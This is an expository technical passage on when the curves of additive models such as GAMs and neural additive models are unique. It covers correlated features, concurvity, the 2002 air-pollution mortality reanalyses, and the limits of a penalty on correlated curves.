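Once the constants are settled, can two different sets of curves still give the same predictions? They can't if every combination of feature values occurs in the data distribution. Take two features and write $F(x_1, x_2) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$. For any two values $a$ and $b$ of the first feature and any value $x_2$ of the second,

$$f_1(a) - f_1(b) = F(a, x_2) - F(b, x_2),$$

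because $\beta$ and $f_2(x_2)$ cancel. The right-hand side contains only predictions, so any other additive model with the same predictions must have the same difference on the left. Keep $b$ fixed and let $a$ vary, and the whole curve follows, up to the single constant $f_1(b)$. Centring supplies that constant. With more features, the same argument holds all the others fixed.

In the hospital model, for example, the 82-year-old's sum was $-1.2$ at a heart rate of 110 and $-1.8$ at 75, and the 40-year-old's sums at the same heart rates were $-3.2$ and $-3.8$. Either patient's two sums are enough to work out that the heart-rate curve is 0.6 higher at 110 than at 75.

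If the two patients had given different answers, no additive model could have produced the numbers. Di Cecco turns this into an exact test. With two features, it is

$$F(a, x_2) - F(b, x_2) - F(a, x_2') + F(b, x_2') = 0$$

for all choices of the four values. Di Cecco proves that a function on a domain containing every combination is additive exactly when differences of this kind vanish for every feature.

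Two theorems about neural models establish that the curves are unique by averaging over the other features instead of holding them fixed. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) adds to a NAM a penalty that can switch off whole feature networks. Its theorem on "effect identifiability" assumes that the true function is additive and that the model's predictions converge to it as the data grow. Under these assumptions, the learned curve for any feature that is independent of all the others converges to the true curve, up to a constant.

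The paper also tests recovery on simulated data with 3,000 rows and 24 features, of which four affect the outcome. It measures the mean squared gap between learned and true curves after the best constant shift. The gap was 0.69 for the sparse NAM, 3.07 for an older sparse additive model fitted by backfitting, and about 6 for two linear methods. Recovery was still far from perfect, since the sparse NAM's squared prediction error was 10.6, of which noise accounts for only 1.

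The more recent theorem, by Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, compares two centred additive models that agree under a reference distribution with independent features. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference between their curves for feature $j$, and $\Delta_\beta$ the difference between their constants. Since the predictions agree,

$$\Delta_\beta + \sum_j \Delta_j(x_j) = 0.$$

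Averaging over all the features removes every $\Delta_j$, because the curves are centred, and leaves $\Delta_\beta = 0$. Now fix feature $k$ at some value and average over the others:

$$\Delta_k(x_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_j(X_j) \mid X_k = x_k\big] = 0.$$

Independence means that knowing $x_k$ doesn't change the distribution of the other features. Each average in the sum is therefore still zero, so $\Delta_k(x_k) = 0$, and the two models have the same curves.

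Centring removes the constants, and the rest of the proof relies on independence. (The theorem also assumes that each feature varies over an interval, but the proof doesn't use this.) If age and heart rate are related, the average of $\Delta_{\text{heart}}$ among 80-year-olds may not be zero, and the last step fails. The models must also agree under the reference distribution, which is a demanding requirement. The theorem doesn't apply to two models that agree on every real patient but disagree on combinations that no patient has.

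### Correlated features: unique curves that are hard to estimate

Few real datasets have independent features, but the curves can be unique even when the features are considerably dependent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) reviews results going back to Stone (1994) that establish uniqueness when the features' joint density on a box stays between two positive bounds, so that no combination of feature values in the box is impossible or vanishingly rare.

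Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, weaken the condition. They rule out features that are exact functions of others, and dependence so strong that it is degenerate. For two features, the second requirement is that the maximal correlation $\rho$, the highest correlation between any function of one feature and any function of the other, is below 1.

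A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the differences between two models' centred curves. Their correlation is at least $-\rho$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_1 + h_2)^2\big] \ge (1 - \rho)\big(\mathbb{E}[h_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[h_2^2]\big).$$

The left side is the mean squared difference between the models' sums. If it is zero and $\rho < 1$, both curve differences must be zero. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves a similar inequality for any number of terms, with a constant that shrinks as terms are added.

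The same inequality explains why curves can be unique and still hard to estimate. Suppose a fitted model's sum has a mean squared error of at most 0.01 relative to the true sum. With independent features, the mean squared errors of the two curves add up to at most 0.01. At $\rho = 0.9$ they can add up to 0.1, and at $\rho = 0.99$ to 1.0, with each curve typically off by about 0.7. These errors nearly cancel in the sum, so accurate predictions don't reveal them. If $\rho$ reaches 1, the inequality no longer limits the curves' errors, and centring may no longer make the curves unique.

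Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes (2026), in *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs*, also point out that accurate predictions alone don't ensure accurate curves. Under density bounds like those above, they construct an estimator whose total error over all the curves shrinks at the same rate as its prediction error as the data grow. How much data that takes depends on how uneven the density is. The constant that keeps their decomposition stable is $p_{\min}/p_{\max}^2$, where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest density. It is 0.125 for a density between 0.5 and 2, but only 0.001 for one between 0.1 and 10.

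Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that their density bounds are restrictive, because the same bounds must hold however many features there are. Ordinary data can violate even a single lower bound. In a housing dataset, for example, no district can average more bedrooms than rooms, so the density is zero in that part of the box.

### Stretches without data

Suppose a hospital has no patients between 60 and 70. The training loss is a sum over patients, so the age curve could rise to $+10$ at 65 without changing the fit. Centring the curve by its average over patients doesn't help, because the gap has no weight in that average. If the average is taken over evenly spaced ages instead, the gap does count, so the curve's arbitrary values there shift the whole curve.

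In a gap in the data, the curve's shape comes from the model's inductive bias. A ReLU network continues in a straight line past its last bend, while a sum of trees stays flat past its last split. Close agreement within an ensemble doesn't rule out inductive bias as the source of the shape, because all the members have the same design and may produce similar curves where there are no data.

Comparing different methods is more informative. On California Housing, Di Cecco overlaid the centred curves from a NAM, backfitting, a shared network and bagged trees. The curves coincided wherever data were dense, even for latitude and longitude, where they have several peaks. They diverged in the tails of features such as average rooms, where few districts constrain them. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not converged. Agreement is weaker evidence,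 since both methods may be biased towards smooth curves.

The data can determine how the two sides of a gap in a curve relate. If some 55-year-olds and some 75-year-olds have a heart rate of 90, their predictions at that rate determine the difference between the age curve's values at 55 and 75. The two ages don't need to share a heart rate if a chain of other patients connects them, each sharing an age or a heart rate with the next. But if a hospital treats everyone under 18 in one ward and everyone else in another, no such chain connects the two groups, because they share neither an age nor a ward. A jump in risk at 18 could then come from the age curve or the ward curve.

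Even when the curves are unique, the model may add them for combinations of features that don't appear in the data. Suppose the hospital has seen 40-year-olds with heart rates of 75 and 110, but 82-year-olds only with a heart rate of 75. The younger patients fix the difference of 0.6 between these two points on the heart-rate curve, so the model predicts $-1.8 + 0.6 = -1.2$ for an 82-year-old with a heart rate of 110. That prediction depends entirely on the assumption of additivity, which can't be tested with these data because the four-point difference needs all four combinations of age and heart rate.

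## Concurvity: when features can stand in for one another

In many datasets, one column repeats information that other columns contain, sometimes in a different form. An additive model can then express the same effect through different curves, and centring doesn't determine which curves it uses. Linear regression has a simpler version of this problem, called multicollinearity.

### From multicollinearity to concurvity

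Features are multicollinear if there are constants $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_K$, with $c_1, \dots, c_K$ not all zero, such that

$$c_0 + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_K x_K = 0$$

for every case in the data. Suppose a housing dataset has columns for bedrooms, other rooms and total rooms. One linear model predicts the price, in thousands, as 10 times the bedrooms plus 20 times the other rooms, and ignores the total. The total minus the bedrooms minus the other rooms is always zero, so we can add 15 times that quantity without changing any prediction. The coefficients become $-5$ for bedrooms, $+5$ for other rooms and $+15$ for the total. Both versions value a house with three bedrooms and four other rooms at 110, but in the new version bedrooms seem to lower the price. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because nobody can add a bedroom to a house while keeping both the other rooms and the total the same.

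Concurvity is the same problem with curves instead of straight lines. The term goes back to Buja and colleagues, in their 1989 analysis of backfitting. Features have exact concurvity if the model can represent centred functions $h_1, \dots, h_K$, not all zero on the data, such that

$$h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_K(x_K) = 0$$

for every case. Without centring, the sum would be some other constant. (The definition that Siems and colleagues give asks only that the functions are not all zero, so taken literally it also covers the constant shifts that centring removes.)

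Now take any fitted model, choose a number $t$, and replace each $f_k$ by $f_k + t\,h_k$. The new sum is

$$\beta + \sum_k \big(f_k(x_k) + t\,h_k(x_k)\big) = \beta + \sum_k f_k(x_k) + t \sum_k h_k(x_k),$$

and the last term is zero. The predictions stay the same for every $t$, and so does the prediction error. If $t$ is large enough, the plots mostly show the functions $h_k$, whatever the outcome is. The value of $t$ in a trained model therefore comes from the random starting weights, the penalties and the other details of training.

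### Two cases of exact concurvity

Let $X_1 = Z$ and $X_2 = |Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. In thermostat data, $X_1$ could be the deviation from the target temperature and $X_2$ the size of that deviation. The features are uncorrelated because positive and negative deviations of the same size are equally common. Although a linear model has unique coefficients here, an additive model can make the same predictions with different curves, because a V-shaped curve for $X_1$ can replace a straight line for $X_2$.

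Suppose that the outcome is simply $X_2$. Then

$$f_1(x_1) = t\,|x_1|, \qquad f_2(x_2) = (1-t)\,x_2$$

predicts it perfectly for any $t$. At $t = 0$, the curve for $X_1$ is flat and the curve for $X_2$ rises. At $t = 1$, the plots show a V for $X_1$ and no effect of $X_2$. At $t = 3$, the curve for $X_2$ slopes downwards, even though the outcome is $X_2$ itself. The V isn't the only shape that can move, either. Both features determine $|Z|$, so any function of $|Z|$ can go from one curve to the other.

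Siems and colleagues trained a NAM on data like these, and the outputs of its two networks had a correlation of 0.92. Even so, the model attributed almost the whole effect to the right feature. The axes of their plot show that $f_1$ varied by only about 0.0015, while $f_2$ varied by about 1 or more. The correlation came from a tiny V shape in $f_1$. Exact concurvity allows many ways to split the effect between the features, but a particular training run can still arrive at a sensible one.

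The other example has two separate clusters. Imagine a study that combines healthy volunteers aged 20 to 30, whose systolic blood pressure is between 100 and 120, with patients aged 60 to 70, whose pressure is between 140 and 160. The groups are equally large, and within each group age and pressure are unrelated. The log-odds of a stroke are $-4$ for every volunteer and $-2$ for every patient. A step of 2 between the groups could belong to the age curve, which has no data between 30 and 60, or to the pressure curve, which has none between 120 and 140. The model can also divide the step between them:

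| Step in age curve | Step in pressure curve | Risk for volunteers | Risk for patients | Risk for a 65-year-old with a pressure of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 0 | +2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| +1 | +1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| +5 | −3 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 73.1% |

All four models fit the study equally well, but their predictions differ for a 65-year-old with low blood pressure. The study includes no such patient, though a doctor might well meet one. The output penalty described earlier would favour the equal split, because two steps of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one step of 2. The penalty therefore gives a unique answer, but there is no medical reason to prefer it.

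As in the previous section, cases that match on one feature still determine part of the other feature's curve. The stroke data determine the age curve's shape between 60 and 70, and the thermostat data determine the difference between $f_1(1)$ and $f_1(-1)$. But the stroke data include no 25-year-old and 65-year-old with the same blood pressure, so a reader can't interpret the difference between the age curve's values at 25 and 65 as an association adjusted for blood pressure.

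### Near concurvity

Exact concurvity is less common in practice than near concurvity, where the sum of the functions $h_k$ is small but not zero. If the sum has mean square $\delta^2$, adding $t h_k$ to each feature's curve changes the predictions by a mean square of $t^2\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is small, the curves can change a lot before the predictions change noticeably.

Take two jointly normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. One model has slopes $(1, 1)$ and therefore predicts $x_1 + x_2$. Another has slopes $(3, -1)$. The difference between their predictions is $2x_1 - 2x_2$, and its mean square is

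$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2X_1 - 2X_2)^2\big] = 4\,(1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0.99) = 0.08.$$

The predictions of the model with slopes $(1, 1)$ have a variance of 3.98, so the two models differ by about 2 percent of that. Yet the curve for $X_2$ rises in one model and falls in the other. By the inequality in the previous section, no other change of this size to the curves would affect the predictions less.

More data can reduce the uncertainty caused by near concurvity, but not by exact concurvity. In a linear regression with 100 cases and noise of variance 1, the standard error of each slope would be about 0.10 if the features were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 it is about 0.71, and reducing it to 0.10 takes roughly 5,000 cases.

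### Why flexible curves make concurvity easier to reach

Concurvity depends on both the data and the functions that the model can represent. Linear models have unique coefficients in both the thermostat and the stroke example because straight lines can't form a V or put a step into a gap. A richer class of functions keeps every combination of functions that already cancelled out and may add new ones. Zhang and colleagues write that replacing splines with neural networks makes the problem worse.

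Siems and colleagues give an example from NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds up components such as a daily and a weekly cycle. Each cycle is a sum of sine and cosine waves:

$$S_p(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \cos\frac{2\pi j t}{p} + b_j \sin\frac{2\pi j t}{p},$$

where $p$ is the length of the cycle and $k$ sets its flexibility. By default the weekly cycle has $k = 3$, so its fastest wave repeats three times a week and can't imitate a daily pattern. From $k = 7$ onwards, the weekly cycle includes a wave that repeats seven times a week, which is exactly the slowest wave of the daily cycle. The two components can now exchange it freely. On an artificial series, the default settings gave uncorrelated components but a root mean squared error of 0.385. With many more waves, the error fell below 0.005, but the components had a correlation of $-0.64$ and contained fast oscillations that largely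 cancelled each other out.

If the feature curves can be extremely flexible, concurvity will appear in any training set. Suppose every patient has a slightly different result on some blood test. A sufficiently jagged curve for that test can assign any number to any patient, so it can copy the contribution of age for the patients in the training data, even if the test has nothing to do with age, though the copy would fail on new patients. Splines avoid this because they are smooth, whereas a NAM depends on regularization such as dropout and weight decay.

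Allowing more flexible functions doesn't always make the worst case of concurvity worse. If the features are jointly normal, nonlinear functions add more ways to trade one feature for another, but none comes closer to cancelling exactly than the best combination of straight lines.

### Air pollution and daily deaths

In 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its limits on airborne particles when statisticians found two faults in the way researchers had been fitting GAMs. Much of the evidence came from studies that compare the number of deaths in a city from day to day with the level of particles. Deaths and pollution both vary with the season and the weather, so the studies used a GAM to separate the effects. A simplified version is

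$$\log \mathbb{E}[\text{deaths}_t] = \alpha + \beta\,\text{PM}_t + s_1(\text{temperature}_t) + s_2(t) + \text{weekday}_t,$$

where $\text{PM}_t$ is the concentration of particles less than 10 micrometres across on day $t$, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are smooth curves. Researchers wanted a single number from this model, the slope $\beta$.

The smooth curves of time and temperature can reproduce part of the variation in pollution. In *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) predicted the particle level in Pittsburgh from these two curves. The correlation between the predicted and actual levels was 0.60.

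Their main discovery was about the statistical program S-Plus, which stopped backfitting after 10 rounds, or earlier if a round changed the fit by less than a tolerance of 0.001. Dominici and colleagues repeated the analysis of the 90 largest US cities with up to 1,000 rounds and a tolerance of $10^{-15}$. They also tried a regression with natural cubic splines of fixed flexibility, which doesn't need backfitting. The table shows the estimated rise in deaths for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre.

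| Method | Rise in deaths | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GAM, default settings (original estimate) | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| GAM, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Regression with natural cubic splines | 0.21% | 0.06 |

The loose settings account for 0.14 of the 0.20 percentage points between the highest and lowest estimates. The other 0.06 comes from changing the model. Concurvity probably contributes to this second part, because a GAM's smoothness penalty flattens the seasonal curve slightly, and the pollution term can pick up what that curve misses. Simulations for Pittsburgh, with a true effect of 0.51 percent, showed the same pattern. The default GAM overestimated the effect by 36 percent on average, the strict GAM by 7 percent and the natural splines by 2 percent.

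The loose settings are a fault of the software, but concurvity makes their consequences worse. In the earlier example, two features have a correlation of 0.99. If their true slopes are $(1, 1)$ and backfitting starts from zero, the first round gives slopes of 1.99 and 0.02, because $X_1$ is fitted first and can stand in for $X_2$ almost completely. Each further round removes only 2 percent of the remaining error in the slopes. After ten rounds the slopes are still 1.83 and 0.18, although the predictions are off by a mean square of only 0.014. Getting both slopes within 0.01 of the truth takes about 230 rounds, so a rule that stops when the fit hardly changes will stop far too early.

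The overlap in Pittsburgh was weaker than this, but the effect of pollution is tiny next to the seasonal swings in deaths, so assigning even a small part of the seasonal variation to the wrong term matters. In further simulations, Dominici and colleagues found that the bias under the default settings grew with concurvity and, in relative terms, as the true effect shrank.

Gradient descent, which NAMs use instead of backfitting, has a similar weakness. For the same two features, plain gradient descent corrects an error in the sum of the slopes about 200 times as fast as an error in their difference. The model can therefore predict well early in training, while the difference between the slopes still depends mostly on the random starting weights.

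The other fault concerned the standard errors. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, distinguish it from the convergence problem, and stricter settings don't fix it. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, explain where it comes from. In a simple version of the model with one smooth curve of time, the variance of the estimated slope is roughly

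$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{(T - r)\,\sigma_\xi^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of days, $r$ the flexibility of the curve, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the outcome and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance of pollution around its own smooth course. Only the day-to-day variation in pollution that the curve can't reproduce helps to estimate the slope. If there is none, $\sigma_\xi^2$ is zero and the slope isn't identifiable. A concurvity of 0.60 means that the curves reproduce about 36 percent of the variance in pollution, which raises the standard error by a quarter. At 0.90 it more than doubles.

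S-Plus didn't make this calculation, which took a lot of computing for long series, and instead computed the standard errors as though the smooth curves were straight lines. A straight line through eight years of data reproduces almost none of the seasonal rise and fall in pollution, so the program missed most of the concurvity, much as an ordinary correlation misses the relation between $Z$ and $|Z|$.

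Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski (2003), in *The Effect of Concurvity in Generalized Additive Models*, showed that the understated standard errors make effects appear significant too often, and argued that all such time series probably contain some concurvity. Flanders, Klein and Tolbert (2005), in *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models*, measured the same fault in another program, SAS. In their worst simulation, with 50 time points and three flexible curves, the estimated slope had a true standard error of 0.0134, but SAS reported 0.0072 on average. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true slope only 72 percent of the time. With real data from Atlanta, the corrected standard errors were only about 10 to 20 percent larger than the reported ones.

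This second fault had little effect on the combined estimate for the 90 cities. The uncertainty of that estimate includes the uncertainty within each city and the variation between cities. Samet and colleagues explain that if the analysis understates one, it overstates the other, so the total stays about the same.

The agency asked for new analyses of nearly 40 published articles, and many of the results appeared in the Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). The link between particles and deaths remained, but the estimated effect was smaller. In 2004, Dominici and colleagues made the curves for time and weather three times as flexible and still found the link, with an estimated effect of 0.2 percent (95 percent interval, 0.05 to 0.35).

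Stiffer curves would have reduced the concurvity, but they can also make the estimate worse. When the 2002 analysis cut the flexibility of Pittsburgh's time curve from 7 to 3 degrees of freedom per year, the estimated effect of pollution rose from 0.51 to 0.73 percent, probably because the pollution term fitted seasonal variation that the time curve could no longer fit.

### How spline software measures concurvity

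The standard R package for GAMs, mgcv, calculates three indices, which The R Project's *GAM concurvity measures* describes. All three divide a curve $f$ into a part $g$ that the other terms can reproduce and a remainder that they can't. The basic measure is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert f \rVert^2},$$

where the norms are sums of squares over the cases in the data. It is 0 if the other terms can reproduce nothing of the curve and 1 if they can reproduce all of it.

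The "worst" index is the highest ratio for any curve that the term could have taken. With two features, it is the square of their maximal correlation among the curves that the splines can represent. It is about 0.98 for the normal features with a correlation of 0.99 and close to 1 for the thermostat. This measure is pessimistic because the curve that gives the highest ratio may be very different from the fitted one.

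The "observed" index uses the fitted curve instead, and can understate concurvity. Suppose the outcome in the thermostat example is the deviation $Z$ itself, and the model fits a straight line for it. No function of $|Z|$ can reproduce any part of that line, so the observed index for this curve is about 0. But the model could add a V to the curve for the deviation and subtract it from the curve for its size without changing its predictions. The last index, "estimate", measures how well the other terms can reproduce the term's basis functions as a whole. It avoids both extremes but is harder to understand, according to the documentation.

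Users can compare each term with all the others together or with one other term at a time. Pairwise comparisons can miss a problem that involves three features. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal features and $X_3$ is their sum, no pair has a ratio above 0.5, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ together reproduce $X_3$ exactly.

These indices rely on the fixed basis functions of splines, which a NAM doesn't have. In 2023, Siems and colleagues knew of no software for GAMs trained by gradient descent that measured concurvity. They measured it as the absolute correlation between the outputs of two feature networks, averaged over all pairs, and added the same quantity to the training loss as a penalty.

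## Penalising correlated curves: what it fixes and what it leaves open

With the penalty that Siems and colleagues add to the loss, training trades accuracy against the correlation between curves. For $K$ features, the quantity to minimise is

$$L + \lambda R_\perp, \qquad R_\perp = \frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i),\, f_j(X_j)\big)\big|,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Corr is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so $R_\perp$ lies between 0 and 1. A flat curve counts as uncorrelated with everything.

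The model estimates the correlations from each batch, so the estimates are more accurate when batches are large. The penalty starts after the first 5 percent of training steps. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, but with 64 to 256 features the calculation took about a millisecond on a laptop. If the features are independent, their curves are uncorrelated, so the penalty has almost no effect.

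The formula ignores the size of the curves. In the thermostat example of the previous section, the two curves had a correlation of 0.92, although the curve for the deviation varied by only about 0.0015. With the penalty, the correlation fell to $-0.03$, while that curve's range grew to about 0.02. Both ranges are negligible next to that of the other curve, so the large improvement in $R_\perp$ made no noticeable difference to the plots.

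The penalty also ignores the sign of the correlation. If two features are identical, the curves $3x$ and $-2x$ largely cancel, while $x/2$ and $x/2$ share the effect equally, yet both pairs have an absolute correlation of 1. Di Cecco describes the penalty as selecting the version with the "least mutual cancellation", but it penalises curves that share an effect just as strongly.

### Why uncorrelated curves can't cancel

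Siems and colleagues support the penalty with a short proof. Suppose that the functions $h_1, \dots, h_K$ add up to a constant for every case, and that every pair of them is uncorrelated. A constant has no variance, so

$$0 = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k h_k\Big) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(h_k) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, h_j) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(h_k).$$

Variances can't be negative, so each must be zero, and each $h_k$ is constant on the data. Uncorrelated curves therefore can't cancel one another unless they are flat. The proof holds for any number of curves, so it also rules out a curve that several others together reproduce.

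Penalising correlations between curves rules out cancellation only if it reduces them to exactly zero, because small correlations can add up. If $K$ curves have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of $-1/(K-1)$, their sum has a variance of zero. For example, eleven such curves with pairwise correlations of $-0.1$ can cancel completely, although $R_\perp$, the average absolute correlation, is only 0.1. With the 57 features of MIMIC-III, an intensive-care dataset that Siems and colleagues also used, complete cancellation is possible at an $R_\perp$ of 0.018, and they measured values of roughly 0.02 to 0.05. This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that it occurred, but a low average doesn't exclude it. The average can also stay low when one pair is strongly correlated. The 57 features form 1,596 pairs, so two perfectly correlated curves raise $R_\perp$ by only 0.0006.

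### What the penalty did in experiments

In the simplest experiment, two features have uniform distributions and the outcome equals $X_1$. Siems and colleagues set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.9 or 1 and trained 40 NAMs from different starting weights for each setting, with and without the penalty.

With independent features, the NAMs attributed the outcome to $X_1$ with or without the penalty. With identical features, the unpenalised NAMs used both, while the penalised ones relied mostly on one or the other, with neither favoured overall. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised NAMs relied on $X_1$ more often. The features can be distinguished from the data in this case, because a model that uses only $X_2$ leaves up to 19 percent of the outcome's variance unexplained.

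The penalty also worked well on the artificial time series with a daily and a weekly cycle. It reduced the correlation between the flexible components from $-0.64$ to 0.0005 and kept the prediction error below 0.005, and the two cycles became visibly distinct.

In the California Housing experiments, which trained 60 NAMs per setting, the improvement came with a loss of accuracy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the average test RMSE rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, or from \$58,000 to \$64,000, an increase of about 22 percent in squared error. (Linear regression had an RMSE of 0.728 in the original NAM experiments.) The curve for median income, which is largely unrelated to the other features, barely changed. The curves for the number of households and for population, which had largely cancelled each other without the penalty, became much flatter with it. Feature importances also varied less from run to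 run.

Siems and colleagues take the flatter curves to reveal "naturally low contributions" from both features. There is another possibility. On a logarithmic scale,

$$\log(\text{population}) - \log(\text{households}) = \log(\text{people per household}),$$

so two opposing curves are exactly what an additive model needs to represent crowding. If crowded districts have cheaper houses, the opposing curves were partly a real effect, and flattening them may account for some of the lost accuracy. A plot of two curves that cancel for most districts is hard to read, but the part that doesn't cancel can still matter.

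The researchers recommend training at many values of $\lambda$ and plotting accuracy against $R_\perp$ to find where further decorrelation starts to reduce accuracy sharply. On all six of their tabular datasets, small to moderate penalties lowered $R_\perp$ with little loss of accuracy. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the curves were nearly uncorrelated even without a penalty.

### Why the penalised curves still aren't unique

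In the earlier example of two identical features, where $Y = X_1 = X_2$, the curves $(x, 0)$ predict perfectly and have no correlation, and so do $(0, x)$. The proof doesn't rule out these two solutions because it applies only to uncorrelated functions. Their difference is $(x, -x)$, which adds up to zero but has a correlation of $-1$. To guarantee a unique solution, the difference between any two sets of uncorrelated curves would also have to be uncorrelated, and in general it isn't.

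There are many more solutions than these two. Zero correlation is only one equation for each pair of features, while a curve can bend in many places. Let $x$ be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let $g(x) = 2|x| - 1$, which has the same mean and variance as $x$. Then the curves

$$f_1(x) = \frac{x + g(x)}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \frac{x - g(x)}{2}$$

add up to $x$, and their covariance is $\frac{1}{4}\big(\mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(g)\big) = 0$. The model predicts perfectly and the penalty is zero. Yet $f_1$ falls from 0 to $-0.5$ and then rises to 1, while $f_2$ rises from $-1$ to 0.5 and then falls to 0. A reader would see two features with turning points at zero, when the outcome rises in a straight line with both. Any other $g$ with the same variance as $x$ works equally well. Trained networks may seldom end up this far from a sensible answer, but in that case the credit belongs to their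 inductive bias.

The same arbitrariness shows up on real data. Across the 60 penalised runs on California Housing, the distribution of importance had two peaks for correlated features, both for longitude and latitude and for total bedrooms and households. A feature was important in some runs, while in others much of its importance shifted to the feature it was correlated with. Each model is easier to read than an unpenalised one, but which feature a reader learns about depends partly on the random starting weights.

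This is a problem for the usual practice of averaging an ensemble. If half of the members have the curves $(x, 0)$ and half have $(0, x)$, the average is $(x/2, x/2)$, which has a correlation of 1 even though every member satisfied the penalty. On the plot, the individual members' lines would form two separate groups, and the average would run between them.

### Uncorrelated curves can be dependent

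*Breaking the Black Box* (2025), which applies the penalty to an additive model for earthquake data, says that minimising it encourages "orthogonal independent features". Orthogonal here means uncorrelated, which is much weaker than independent. The two bent curves above are uncorrelated, but since both depend on the same $x$, the value of one nearly determines the other. In their experiment with identical features, Siems and colleagues also note that the penalised outputs were uncorrelated but still had a clear nonlinear relationship.

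Zhang and colleagues ran into the problem with an outcome that depends on the smaller of two features, and they suggest penalising dependence of any kind. Their candidate is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It starts from a measure of how similar two values are, typically

$$s(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2},$$

which is 1 for equal values and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let $u$ and $v$ be the outputs of two curves for one random case, and $u'$ and $v'$ their outputs for another. Then

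$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \mathbb{E}[s(u,u')\,s(v,v')] + \mathbb{E}[s(u,u')]\,\mathbb{E}[s(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\big[\mathbb{E}_{u'}[s(u,u')]\;\mathbb{E}_{v'}[s(v,v')]\big].$$

Roughly, HSIC tests whether cases with similar outputs on one curve also tend to have similar outputs on the other. With this measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the outputs are independent. Suppose a thermostat records deviations of $-1$, 0 and 1 equally often, with sizes 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between deviation and size is zero, but HSIC is about 0.014.

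Zhang and colleagues don't test HSIC as a penalty for NAMs. Such a penalty would exclude the bent curves, but it wouldn't make the solution unique either. Both $(x, 0)$ and $(0, x)$ would have zero penalty, since a flat curve is independent of everything. The same is true of some solutions with misleading plots. For $x$ uniform between $-1$ and $1$, let $f_1$ be $-\frac12$ below zero and $+\frac12$ above it, and let $f_2(x) = x - f_1(x)$, a sawtooth. On either side of zero, $f_2$ is uniform between $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, so it is independent of $f_1$. The two outputs add up to $x$, but the plots show a jump at zero that isn't in the data.

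### When the true curves are correlated

In the examples so far, the outcome depended on one feature, or on two that are interchangeable. In practice, correlated features often both matter. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be normal features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise. The correct curves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are unique, and ordinary training would find them with enough data. But they have a correlation of 0.8, so the penalty discourages them.

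A model can avoid the penalty by using only one feature. The curves $1.8x_1$ and 0 have no correlation, but their squared error is 0.36 higher than the correct model's. The correct model has a penalty of $0.8\lambda$, so the wrong model has the lower total loss for any $\lambda$ above 0.45. Its plots would show one feature with nearly twice its true effect and the other with no effect, even though the curves would be stable and uncorrelated.

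Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this problem in general terms. They consider an outcome that is the sum of a direct effect $f_X(X)$ and another term that depends on $Z$. If a method makes its estimate for $X$ uncorrelated with every function of $Z$, they prove, the estimate is at least as close to the residual effect,

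$$f_X(X) - \mathbb{E}[f_X(X) \mid Z],$$

as it is to the direct effect. The residual effect is what remains of the direct effect after removing everything that $Z$ can predict. In the example, the residual effect of $X_1$ is $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. This depends on both features, so no curve for $X_1$ alone can represent it. The concurvity penalty demands less than the theorem assumes, because it compares each curve only with the other fitted curves. But it pulls in the same direction.

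Pfeuffer and colleagues also tested the penalty in simulations where $X$ is a small image with stripes of varying brightness, and $Z$ is a number that partly determines the brightness. One network received the image and another received $Z$. For each sample size, the researchers chose the $\lambda$ that came closest to the true residual effect on separate simulated data, which a real user could not do. Their own method still approached both the direct and the residual effect faster than the penalty did. It trains the image network without $Z$, then refits only its last layer, together with a term for $Z$, on data that the network hasn't seen. The image part therefore has far fewer parameters with which to reproduce $Z$ during refitting.

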